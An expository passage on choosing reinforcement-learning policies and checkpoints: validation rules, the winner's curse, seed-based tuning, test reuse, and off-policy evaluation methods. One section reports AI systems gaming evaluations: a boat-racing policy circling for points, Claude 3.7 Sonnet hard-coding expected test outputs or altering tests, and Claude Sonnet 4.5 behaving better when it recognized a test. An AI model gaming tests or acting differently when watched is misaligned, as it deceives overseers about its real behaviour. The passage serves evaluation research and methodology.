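The researchers applied each rule to their PPO runs, 30 for each of the seven control tasks. For the validation rule, they ran each policy they checked from the same five starting states, which were separate from the 500 used for the reference values. They spaced these checks so that validation used about 20% of the resources that training did. The table shows how often one rule picked a better policy than another, leaving out ties. Degradation, as before, runs from 0 (the current policy is the best so far) to 1 (it is no better than the average).

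| Degradation | Validation beats last | Validation beats training | Training beats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

When training was stable, the training rule did slightly worse than keeping the last policy. The validation rule won more often as training became less stable.

These percentages don't show how large the wins were, and many were small. The researchers scored each pick from 0 (the worst policy seen so far) to 1 (the best). They split training into three phases, which gave 63 combinations of rule, task and phase. The median pick scored above 0.75 in 61 of them. The other two were the "last" and "training" rules in the early phase of training a four-legged walker, where the medians were below 0.25.

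The results cover only PPO, and algorithms that learn from stored experience may degrade differently. The researchers also chose settings for the training and validation rules, such as the number of episodes to average, based on the rules' accuracy on these same tasks. This probably makes both rules look slightly better relative to the last rule, which has no settings to tune, but accuracy didn't depend much on the exact settings.

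Five episodes per policy can be enough to rank policies fairly well. When the researchers ranked all the policies in a run from five starting states, the rank correlation with the ranking from 500 averaged between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task. On a fixed budget, spending more episodes on each check means checking fewer policies, so the rule is more likely to miss a good one. Using the same starting states for every policy also helps. Stable Baselines3 draws new ones at each check by default, so a policy can score highest because its starting states were easy.

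### The validation score is inflated too

A validation score is an unbiased estimate of any one policy's performance, but the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect for language models that learn from example answers rather than from rewards. In each of 75 training runs, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

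They also picked the checkpoint using a separate validation set of about 300 questions. The chosen checkpoint was 0.01 points better than the last one on new questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35, so the selection may not have helped. Picking by validation loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the example answers, was 0.7 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. A team that wants accurate answers should therefore validate on accuracy, and should check that its chosen policy beats the last one before concluding that the selection helped.

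Reinforcement learning is often less stable than this kind of training, so there may be more to gain from choosing among checkpoints. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares methods of training language models by reinforcement learning, and recalculates its results under several rules for choosing the checkpoint. Taking the best checkpoint, rather than the one reached after a fixed amount of training, added an average of 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. That gain is partly real improvement and partly luck. Several pairs of methods that were less than a point apart changed order when the rule changed.

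Evaluators can avoid inflated scores by picking the checkpoint on one set of episodes or tasks and reporting its score on another. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, picks each checkpoint on validation tasks and reserves the public benchmark Terminal-Bench for the final scores. It picks checkpoints for rival methods the same way, so a method that gets worse late in training can still be scored on its earlier, better checkpoint.

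### Settings tuned on a few seeds

Before choosing a policy, teams usually choose training settings, such as the learning rate. They train with each combination of settings on a few seeds and keep the combination with the best average score, which a lucky seed can raise. Deploying the network from the lucky run keeps the benefit, because it is in the network's weights. But if the team retrains with the winning settings, for example for a new race track, the seeds will be new and the result will probably be worse.

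*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* showed in 2023 how large the difference can be. Its experiments included tuning PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. One search method picked settings at random. Another, called DEHB, bred new settings from good ones and gave up on poor ones after short training runs. Each search could spend the equivalent of ten full training runs, and the researchers then trained with the winning settings on ten new seeds. The table gives the average cost, so lower numbers are better:

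| Seeds per setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one seed per setting, the settings DEHB selected did almost five times worse on new seeds than on the tuning seeds. They scored slightly better than random search's selections during tuning but much worse on new seeds, so a team relying on the tuning scores would have chosen the wrong settings. In the game Bigfish, the setting that a third search method selected also did about five times worse on new seeds.

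Using more tuning seeds brought random search's scores closer to its true performance, but didn't help DEHB on this task. Averaging over more seeds seems to make the search harder, and at ten seeds both methods found worse settings even by their own tuning scores. Results varied a lot between repeats of the same search, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap. On the larger tasks in the same paper, DEHB was the most reliable method.

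Results from a few seeds can be badly misleading because training runs often either work or fail, with little in between. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained the algorithm DQN 250 times to balance a pole on a cart, with the same settings each time. About 70% of the runs ended up near 20 points and 30% near 250, for an average of about 89. With three seeds, the chance that all three runs succeed is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if a team tries 48 combinations of settings that all perform this way, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them succeeds in all three runs, and the team would then report about 250 points for a combination that averages 89.

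Patterson and colleagues measured how often this kind of luck leads to wrong conclusions. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times with each setting, which gave them a reliable ranking for each task. Then they simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs. On Acrobot, 47% of the simulated papers with three runs per setting ranked the algorithms wrongly, as did 22% of those with 30 runs and 1% of those with 100. On the pole-balancing task, 7% were wrong with three runs and none with ten.

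Patterson and colleagues' remedy is to use a few runs per setting to choose the settings, then train again with the winning settings on many new seeds, perhaps 100, and report only the new results. Running that many seeds is feasible because only one combination of settings is retrained. They also require each algorithm to use the same settings on every task, so that the choice is based on all the tasks together. With this requirement, three tuning runs per setting on each task were enough to produce the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated experiments.

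That second requirement is useful for comparing algorithms but less useful for choosing a policy to deploy. Settings chosen to suit every task are often poor on a particular one, and DeepQ, a variant of DQN, did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks. A team with a single product can tune for that product and still retrain on new seeds. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) does this, tuning on four seeds and reporting results from ten new ones.

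In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies from fixed datasets with ten algorithms. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, but among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It therefore makes sense to try many settings on a few seeds first, then use the remaining runs to try the best settings on new seeds.

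Close agreement between three seeds is weak evidence that a score is reliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran its methods on 20 seeds for each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which gave a narrow margin of error, but the results of the next 17 were inconsistent with them.

### Using the same test again and again

Reusing a test can inflate its scores even if the team keeps it separate from training. Each time the engineers use the scores to decide what to keep, they favor policies that happen to suit that test.

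Suppose a team trains ten policies a week for 20 weeks, tests each in 50 trials, and keeps the one with the best score so far. If every policy has a true success rate of 80%, the best score will average a little over 88% after the first week and about 94% after 20 weeks. The team would seem to be making steady progress, but the best score rises only because it is the highest of 200 scores instead of ten.

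Textbooks therefore forbid choosing settings on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking this rule. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks of image, signal and language classification, using eight kinds of model on each. In each repeat, they drew 30 random combinations of settings and trained a model with each. They chose one of the 30 models by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

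Choosing models on the test set raised their reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The gain was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The CIFAR-10 models chosen on the test set had no real advantage on a second set of photographs collected in the same way.

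Fregonara and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they disclose it, because the inflation was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats, and the same model ranked first on all five benchmarks whichever set was used for tuning. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the validation set and tuning on the test set led to exactly the same settings in almost half of the repeats, so those scores weren't inflated. Fregonara and colleagues accept that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't.

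These results are convincing for the cases studied, but a team choosing a reinforcement-learning policy has more reason to worry about inflated scores. The inflation was largest where data were scarce and training was noisy, and a robot test with 50 trials has less data and more noise than any of these benchmarks. The rankings also compared averages over 30 repeats for each kind of model, which cancels out much of the luck, and a team picking a single policy to deploy doesn't benefit from that averaging.

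Random search is also a mild way to reuse a test, because it ignores earlier results when it draws new settings. Fregonara and colleagues point out that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more, and that their experiment doesn't cover many groups reusing a test for years. Engineers do learn from earlier scores. If a policy fails in scenario 17, they may change the reward until it passes. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, but scenario 17 is then no longer independent evidence of how the policy will handle similar situations.

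Choosing the test conditions after seeing the results has a similar effect. Omi and colleagues compared ten continuous-control algorithms on 57 datasets, then drew random subsets of those datasets. The top algorithm differed from the overall winner in about a quarter of the subsets of ten datasets and 15% of the subsets of 20. By choosing among the subsets, they could make any of three algorithms the clear winner. A team that drops "unrepresentative" conditions late in a project can do the same thing by accident, so it should settle on its test conditions before seeing any scores.

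To avoid inflated scores from a reused test, a team can hold back a final test that nobody looks at until the choice is made. This is easier with simulators than with photographs, because simulators can generate new episodes from new seeds. But a new seed changes only what it controls, which may include the starting positions but not the track or the weather. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends holding back whole scenarios as well. For a policy that routes traffic through a communications network, these might include link failures and unusually busy days.

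### Candidates that the test cannot tell apart

Several candidates can get the same score on a clean, unused test and behave very differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but differ in ways that matter in use. For example, the paper showed that image classifiers trained with different seeds could have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but clearly different accuracy on pixelated ones.

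In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the far right. A policy that looks for the coin and a policy that just runs to the right earn the same return on such levels, so testing them on thousands of new levels of the same kind would not separate them. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, their trained policy often ran past it to the end of the level.

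If a team's candidates include both kinds of policy, its test can't help it choose between them. The score is correct for levels with the coin on the right and too high for any others. Running more trials makes the team more confident in the score, but the score still doesn't apply to the levels its customers will play.

The problem becomes visible when candidates with equal scores perform differently under new conditions. To find such conditions, testers can separate things that always appeared together in training, like the coin and the right-hand wall. For example, if the AI opponents in a racing game always brake at the same point before a corner, one policy may learn to watch the car in front while another learns to brake at that point on the track. The two policies would look the same until a human driver in front of them braked early.

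This is a good reason to keep several finalists made in different ways, as GT Sophy's team did, until tests of this kind have distinguished them. Ten checkpoints from one run may all share the same weakness. These tests only cover differences that testers have thought of, so a tie on many of them is still weaker evidence that two policies are equally good than a tie in actual use.

### Flawed rewards and recognizable tests

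A score can measure the reward accurately even when the reward is a poor measure of what the team wants. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a policy on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The policy found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players but never finished the race. Language models that write code can do something similar. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't find a general solution, it sometimes returned the exact values a test expected or changed the test, according to the system card, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2025.

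Picking the highest-scoring candidate makes this problem worse, because if one in 200 has learned such a trick, it may well come first. Testing on new seeds doesn't help, because the trick works on them too. Testers can catch it by scoring the finalists on something the reward left out, such as finishing position in a boat race or a hidden set of tests for a program. They can also watch recordings of the top candidates, which takes minutes and would have shown the boat's trick immediately.

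A language model may also behave better in a test because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. A model can also suspect a test without saying so, so that figure is a poor estimate of how often the model suspected one. Anthropic's researchers therefore weakened the patterns inside the network that seemed to represent this suspicion. In some cases the model then behaved worse, so its ordinary test scores had evidently depended in part on recognizing the test.

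More trials in the same artificial setting would repeat that bias. Testers can reduce it by building tests from real tasks, with the untidy files and ordinary requests that a model receives in use, and by comparing the results with samples of the model's behavior after release. If candidates differ in how well they recognize tests, the bias could affect which one is chosen as well as the estimates, since the candidate that recognizes tests best could outscore one that behaves better in use.

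## Ranking candidates from logged data

A hospital records which treatment each patient received and what happened next, and a tutoring app records exercises and answers. If a team could use such records to find the best of 200 candidate policies, it wouldn't have to try bad ones on patients or students. But the records contain only the outcomes of the old policy's actions, and a candidate would often have acted differently.

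Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy, the *logging policy*, to estimate how another policy would perform. The obvious way to use these estimates is to compute one for every candidate and choose the candidate with the highest.

### Reweighting past episodes

Importance sampling keeps the logged episodes as they are and gives more weight to those that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. The weight of episode *i* is a product over its steps:

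*w*ᵢ = Π π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is everything observed up to step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action in the log, π is the candidate's probability of taking that action, and *b* is the logging policy's. If the *n* logged episodes had returns *G*ᵢ, the estimate of the candidate's value is

*V̂*(π) = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ

Suppose the logging policy brakes early or late with equal probability at each corner, and the candidate brakes late 80% of the time. A logged episode with the actions late, late, early has a weight of 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4, or about 1.02. A return of 10 points from this episode would count as about 10.2.

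The estimate is unbiased if the team knows the logging policy's probabilities and if that policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the logging policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the team can't use its data to evaluate a candidate that takes a different action there.

The weights cause trouble in long episodes because they are products. To isolate the effect, suppose every episode earns exactly 1 point whatever the driver does, so the candidate's true value is 1 and any error comes from the weights. At one corner, the average squared weight is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36. Over *T* corners it is 1.36^*T*, so the variance of the weight is 1.36^*T* − 1. With 1,000 logged episodes:

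| Steps per episode | Standard deviation of the weight | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 2,180 | 69 |

In an episode of 50 corners, the candidate would typically brake late 40 times. The coin-tossing policy brakes late 40 or more times in only about one episode in 84,000. Most sets of 1,000 episodes contain no such episode and give an estimate well below 1, but a single one would push the estimate above 15.

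A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. This keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns and usually reduces the variance a lot, but it introduces some bias. When one weight is much larger than the rest, the estimate is close to the return of that single episode.

### Unbiased estimates can still rank badly

A method that overestimates every candidate by 30 points still ranks them perfectly. Estimates that are right on average can nevertheless produce a bad ranking, because the team has only one dataset and chance errors in it can put a worse candidate ahead of a better one. Researchers therefore measure ranking separately from the accuracy of the estimates. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the estimates matches the true order, and regret@*k* is the selection regret if the team keeps the *k* candidates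 with the highest estimates and then picks the best of them.

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) showed that importance sampling can select the worse of two policies more often than not. Live trials can do this too. If one policy always earns 0.1 points and another earns 1 point in 20% of episodes and nothing otherwise, the second is better on average but loses 80% of comparisons based on one trial each. The problem can persist with importance sampling at sample sizes where live trials would reliably identify the better policy.

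The main example is a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the agent reaches the tenth state, where each further step right earns 10 points. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the logging policy picks left or right at random. One candidate goes left 99% of the time and earns about 200 points per episode, while the other goes right 99% of the time and earns about 1,700. With 1,000 logged episodes, importance sampling gave the worse candidate the higher estimate around 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so around 95% of the time.

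Both candidates differ from the logging policy by the same amount, so the weights don't favor either. The better candidate loses because its reward comes from long runs of right turns, which random behavior rarely produces, while the worse candidate's reward appears often in the logs. Doroudi and colleagues point out that a person glancing at the data would see the pattern.

Importance sampling also favors policies that do well in short episodes, because long episodes multiply more ratios and usually end up with tiny weights. In a second example, half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. One candidate does well in the short episodes and averages about 1.4 points in live trials, while the other does well in the long ones and averages about 40. The median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 for the first candidate and 0.01 for the second. This matters for tutoring apps and chatbots,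 where a bad policy may make people quit early, producing the short episodes that get large weights.

To fix this, Doroudi and colleagues compute a separate weighted estimate for each episode length, then combine the estimates according to how common each length is. In the second example, this always led to the same choice as live trials. The method is harder to apply when the policy itself affects how long episodes last, because they then have to estimate how common each length would be under the candidate. Their approximation for that case worked reasonably well but could still pick the wrong policy when the two were close.

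The paper also proposes a rule that picks a policy only if the gap between the two estimates exceeds a margin, which depends on the largest possible weight. Otherwise, it makes no choice. The rule provides a guarantee, but the largest possible weight in the ten-state chain is 1.98²⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, so it would practically never pick a policy there.

### Learning what would have happened

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the long products by working with single steps. It learns the candidate's *value function*, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the return the candidate would collect from now on if it took action *a* in state *s* and then followed its own rule. That function satisfies the Bellman equation:

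*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *r* is the next reward, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is what the candidate would do there.

The method splits the logs into transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It starts with a network that outputs zero. It then computes the target *r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for every transition using the current network, trains the network to predict these targets, and repeats. After one round the network predicts the next reward, after two rounds the next two rewards, and so on. The candidate's estimated value is the average of *Q* over the starting states.

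In the ten-state chain, 1,000 random episodes reach the tenth state about 370 times, which is enough to learn that going right there earns 10 points. The repeated rounds carry this value back to the earlier states, so no logged episode has to look like one of the candidate's from start to finish.

The weakness is that the network must estimate the value of actions that are rare in the logs. If an estimate is too high, the next round's estimates build on that error. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the process often diverged for policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a popular method of learning from logs.

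A learned model of the environment can also fill in what the logs don't show. *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, which is to train networks to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action, run the candidate in this learned model, and average the returns. Small errors at each step can grow into a large one over an episode. *Doubly robust* methods start from a learned value function and use importance weights to correct its errors.

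The 2021 DOPE benchmark compared six such methods on logged data from simulated control tasks. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), fitted Q-evaluation and learned models did best on all its measures and most datasets, ahead of importance sampling and a doubly robust method. DOPE's candidates were snapshots saved at exponentially increasing intervals during training, so they probably ranged from weak to strong, which is easier to rank than a group of similarly strong policies. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) names a learned model from 2024, the energy-based transition model, as the best method on the benchmark.

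### Checking a value function against the logs

Many training methods produce a value function along with each policy. A team can choose among the policies without evaluating them by computing each function's Bellman error, which is the amount by which it violates the Bellman equation on the logged transitions. The team then picks the policy whose function has the lowest error. The equation here assumes that the best available action is taken at the next step, so only the value function of an optimal policy satisfies it exactly.

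The error is hard to measure because the equation averages over possible next states, but the logs usually show only one next state for each action. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state B, where the reward is 0, or state C, where it is 10. The correct values are 5 for the action, 0 for B and 10 for C. Yet the correct function seems to be off by 5 every time the action appears, because the next state is worth either 0 or 10. Its squared error is 25 on the first step and 0 on the second, or 25 in total. A wrong function that also assigns 5 to the action, but 2.5 to B and 7.5 to C, has a squared error of 6.25 on each step, or 12.5 in total. The wrong function therefore scores better on this naive measure. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because a second independent sample of the next state would solve it.

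*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES) to separate true violations of the Bellman equation from chance. IBES trains a second network to predict the mismatch between the equation's two sides from the state and action alone. Chance variation can't be predicted from these inputs, so it averages out, leaving the network to predict the true violation. Since this is an ordinary prediction task, the team can choose the second network's size by comparing accuracy on held-out data.

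Bellman error can rank policies wrongly even when it is measured correctly. A value function that is exactly 100 times too large everywhere still ranks the actions correctly and gives an optimal policy, but its Bellman error is very large. Choosing the candidate with the lowest Bellman error would therefore favor a slightly noisy value function with a worse policy, however much data the team had.

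### How much data a choice needs

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, selecting a policy is no easier than evaluating one, even though a team can know that one policy is better than another without knowing the value of either.

The proof that selecting a policy can't require much less data than evaluating one turns a selection method into an evaluation method. Suppose a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. The proof adds a first step to the environment, where the agent can either take a fixed reward of 50 and stop or run the policy. The selection method then chooses between these options. If it picks the policy, the value is probably above 50, so the next comparison uses a reward of 75. Seven such comparisons locate the value to within a point. If selection needed much less data than evaluation, this procedure would evaluate policies with less data than earlier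 theorems show is necessary.

Those theorems imply that the number of logged episodes needed in the worst case grows at least like *A*^(*H*−1)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where *A* is the number of actions, *H* is the number of steps and ε is the tolerated regret. For two actions and 50 steps, *A*^(*H*−1) is about 560 trillion.

The theorem describes the worst case, and real problems are usually easier. If all the candidates are equally good, for example, any choice is right, although evaluating them may still be hard. Fitted Q-evaluation can work with a reasonable amount of data if the logs cover what every candidate would do and the network can represent the value functions. For Bellman-error methods, the logs must also cover what an optimal policy would do, and at least one candidate's value function must be nearly optimal. A team usually can't check that last condition from logs,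 and if it fails, more data doesn't remove the resulting error.

When these conditions hold, Bellman-error methods can need less data. On ordinary and randomized versions of two small control tasks, IBES often chose better candidates than fitted Q-evaluation when there were few episodes. Fitted Q-evaluation sometimes badly overestimated one candidate, while IBES sometimes assigned the smallest error to a function that was far from optimal. Using fitted Q-evaluation to shortlist ten candidates and then IBES to pick one of them worked consistently well.

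The results on Atari video games were much worse. The researchers trained 90 policies with different settings and evaluated them with fitted Q-evaluation on five datasets. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout, which means that about 56% and 51% of pairs of policies were in the right order. These figures appear to pool the five datasets, so they may understate how well the method ranks policies within one dataset. But when the researchers selected policies, neither fitted Q-evaluation nor IBES, nor the two combined, consistently beat picking at random. On Breakout, IBES tended to pick networks with little training, probably because their values, and therefore their errors, were small.

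These were standard datasets that nobody had designed to be difficult. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also note that in most papers on learning from logs, researchers choose the settings by running policies in the real environment. The published scores therefore depend on testing that a team with only logs can't do.

### Choosing the estimator

Fitted Q-evaluation requires choosing a network size, a learning rate and a number of rounds, and a learned model also has settings to choose. Different settings can give different rankings, so a team that uses an estimator to choose a policy may still have to guess which estimator is best.

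Liu, Zhao and colleagues address this with a method called LSTD-Tournament. For a single policy, it takes several candidate value functions *Q*₁, …, *Q*ₘ from different estimators and gives each one a loss:

loss of *Q*ᵢ = the largest, over all *k*, of | average of *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) × [*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *r* − *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)] |

The method selects the function with the smallest loss. The term in square brackets is the mismatch on one logged transition, and the method averages these mismatches without squaring them. For the correct function, the mismatches average to zero in every state, so they still average to zero when multiplied by any function of the state and action.

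In the earlier example with states B and C, the correct function has a loss of 0. The wrong function's mismatches are +2.5 in B and −2.5 in C. They would cancel in a plain average, but multiplying them by the correct values, 0 and 10, leaves only the mismatch in C. The wrong function therefore gets a positive loss and is rejected. The method needs at least one candidate that is correct or close to it.

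LSTD-Tournament's guarantee requires four times as much data to halve the error, compared with 16 times for BVFT, an earlier tournament method. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using 15 versions of the simulator that differed in gravity or random noise. With 3,200 logged transitions, it was reliable throughout, while some other methods did better in particular conditions but failed badly in others. LSTD-Tournament also generally outperformed more complicated methods that could use the simulators, which surprised the researchers.

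These experiments are reported as preliminary, and all use one robot. Most of the methods also got worse when the logs contained less of the behavior of the policy being evaluated, so choosing a better estimator doesn't make up for missing data.

### Predicted gains where none were possible

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, shows that accurate predictions on held-out data aren't enough to justify trusting a model.

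A review of the journal *Management Science* covered papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimate a model from data, use it to improve a decision and report the gain. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. Of the 55, 53 calculated the gain with *model-based evaluation*, which uses a fitted model to predict the outcomes of decisions nobody had made. In 35 of the 53, the same model both chose the decisions and scored them. The most common defense, in 25 papers, was that the model was accurate, and 19 cited stable results. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain.

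Bastani and colleagues tested how wrong such a calculation can be by simulating the real problem of assigning refugees to American towns so that as many as possible find work. Earlier papers had reported gains of 22% to 75% from algorithms that do this. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score, so no one was especially suited to any particular place. Because every location was filled to capacity, all assignments produced the same expected number of jobs, and the true gain from any algorithm was zero.

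The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more among 43 locations, and repeated the assignment and scoring 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model one of the earlier papers had used, the calculation produced false gains of around 60%. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains, but did worse than the boosted trees in other versions of the simulation. Importance weighting gave the right answer on average, but with 43 locations its estimates were too noisy to be much use.

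The simulation shows that this way of scoring the real refugee algorithms would have reported a large gain whether or not they worked, but it doesn't show that they fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the earlier teams before publishing it, and one team responded by developing estimates that don't rely on a model.

### Why splitting the data doesn't help

With live trials, scoring the winner on trials that weren't used to choose it removes the winner's curse. The same idea seems to apply to logged data, where one model can be trained to choose the decisions and another, trained on separate data, can score them. Four of the 53 papers did this.

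Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why ranking candidates from logged data can fail. A dose can be anything from 0 to 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly assigned doses. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, because it is wrong mainly in the last hundredth of the range. But it predicts the greatest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero.

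Splitting the data changes nothing here, because a line fitted to the other half would be the same and would also predict 99.5. Splitting removes errors that come from chance, since these differ between the halves, but an error that comes from the shape of the model appears in both. The search for the best decision then favors the decisions whose value this error overstates most.

A more flexible model could fit the drop but would have a similar problem. To avoid fitting noise, such models pull their estimates toward simpler patterns where data are scarce. If almost all refugees went to one town in the past, there is little evidence about who would do better in the other, and the model falls back on the same simple pattern each time. Its predictions are then stable and accurate for past assignments but wrong for new ones.

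Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to build a convincing model but too little to detect its errors with importance weighting.

### From single decisions to long episodes

Each refugee in the simulation received one decision, whereas a racing policy makes thousands in an episode. The result is still relevant because a single decision is an episode with one step. It shows that there is no general guarantee that a learned value function or model will give reliable estimates, since both predict unobserved outcomes, as the refugee models did. Longer episodes create more opportunities for error, because a candidate that acts differently early on will reach states that the logs hardly contain.

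The 60% figure doesn't carry over to policy selection. The refugee algorithm searched a huge number of possible assignments for the one its model scored highest. A team with 200 finished policies has far fewer options, and if it trained them in a simulator rather than on the logs, they haven't been tuned to exploit the estimator's errors. The study also measured false gains, not rankings. A model that overestimated every candidate by 60% would still rank them correctly, though there is no reason to expect the errors to be so even.

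Bastani and colleagues recommend against model-based evaluation and discuss newer methods that build on importance weighting. That advice is hard to follow for long episodes, because the weights become useless after a few dozen steps. Evaluators often have to choose between an estimate with unknown bias and one with too much variance to be useful, which is a good reason to run live trials.

### Penalizing uncertain estimates

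The highest estimate often belongs to a candidate that the logs hardly cover. A *pessimistic* rule instead picks the candidate with the highest lower confidence limit. If policy A has an estimate of 90 with a standard error of 10, and policy B has an estimate of 85 with a standard error of 2, their 95% intervals start at about 70 and 81, so the rule picks B.

In *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2023) divide the logs into chunks. They train each candidate on the first chunk and evaluate it on the second, then train on the first two and evaluate on the third, and so on. They compute the estimates and standard errors with a doubly robust method. On a navigation task with 70 candidates, the correlation with true performance was 0.90, compared with 0.82 for fitted Q-evaluation and 0.76 for weighted importance sampling. Their approach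 found the best candidate, which the other methods missed, and also did well on five other tasks.

The interval covers only errors due to chance. Its main theorem assumes that every candidate would approach the optimal policy as the data grew, which is a strong assumption for 70 assorted networks. Yang and colleagues offer variants that allow for bias. But if an estimate has a large error and a small standard error, as the straight line's did at the highest dose, subtracting the standard error won't stop an overrated candidate from ranking first.

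### Repeating the split

Teams that train on logs usually hold back part of them for choosing among the resulting policies. When good episodes are rare, the outcome may depend on how they are divided between the two parts. No method can learn from good episodes if the training part has none, and the team can't recognize a good policy if the held-out part has none.

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, therefore split the logs in half at random several times. For each split they train a policy with every combination of algorithm and settings and estimate its value on the other half. They average the estimates for each combination, take the best combination, and train it again on all the data. These are the true returns of the resulting policies on three of their tasks, along with those of the best available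 choice:

| Task | Two-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sepsis treatment, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Robot transport | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, mixed-quality data | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

Five-fold cross-validation also uses five splits, but it evaluates each policy on only a fifth of the data, which is too little for these estimators. On the sepsis task, the advantage of repeated splits over a single one shrank as the number of patients rose to 5,000.

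Nie and colleagues also tried a pessimistic rule on the sepsis task, but it chose badly. They trained each policy once and calculated a lower bound on its performance by resampling the held-out data. They suggest that this bound was too conservative. It also didn't account for luck in the training half, which Yang and colleagues' repeated training partly captures. The case for pessimism therefore depends a good deal on how the team calculates the bound.

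Repeated splitting selects a way of training, so it can't help a team choose among networks that are already trained. The final training run also uses all the data, so none is left to estimate how well the final policy will perform.

### When logs are enough

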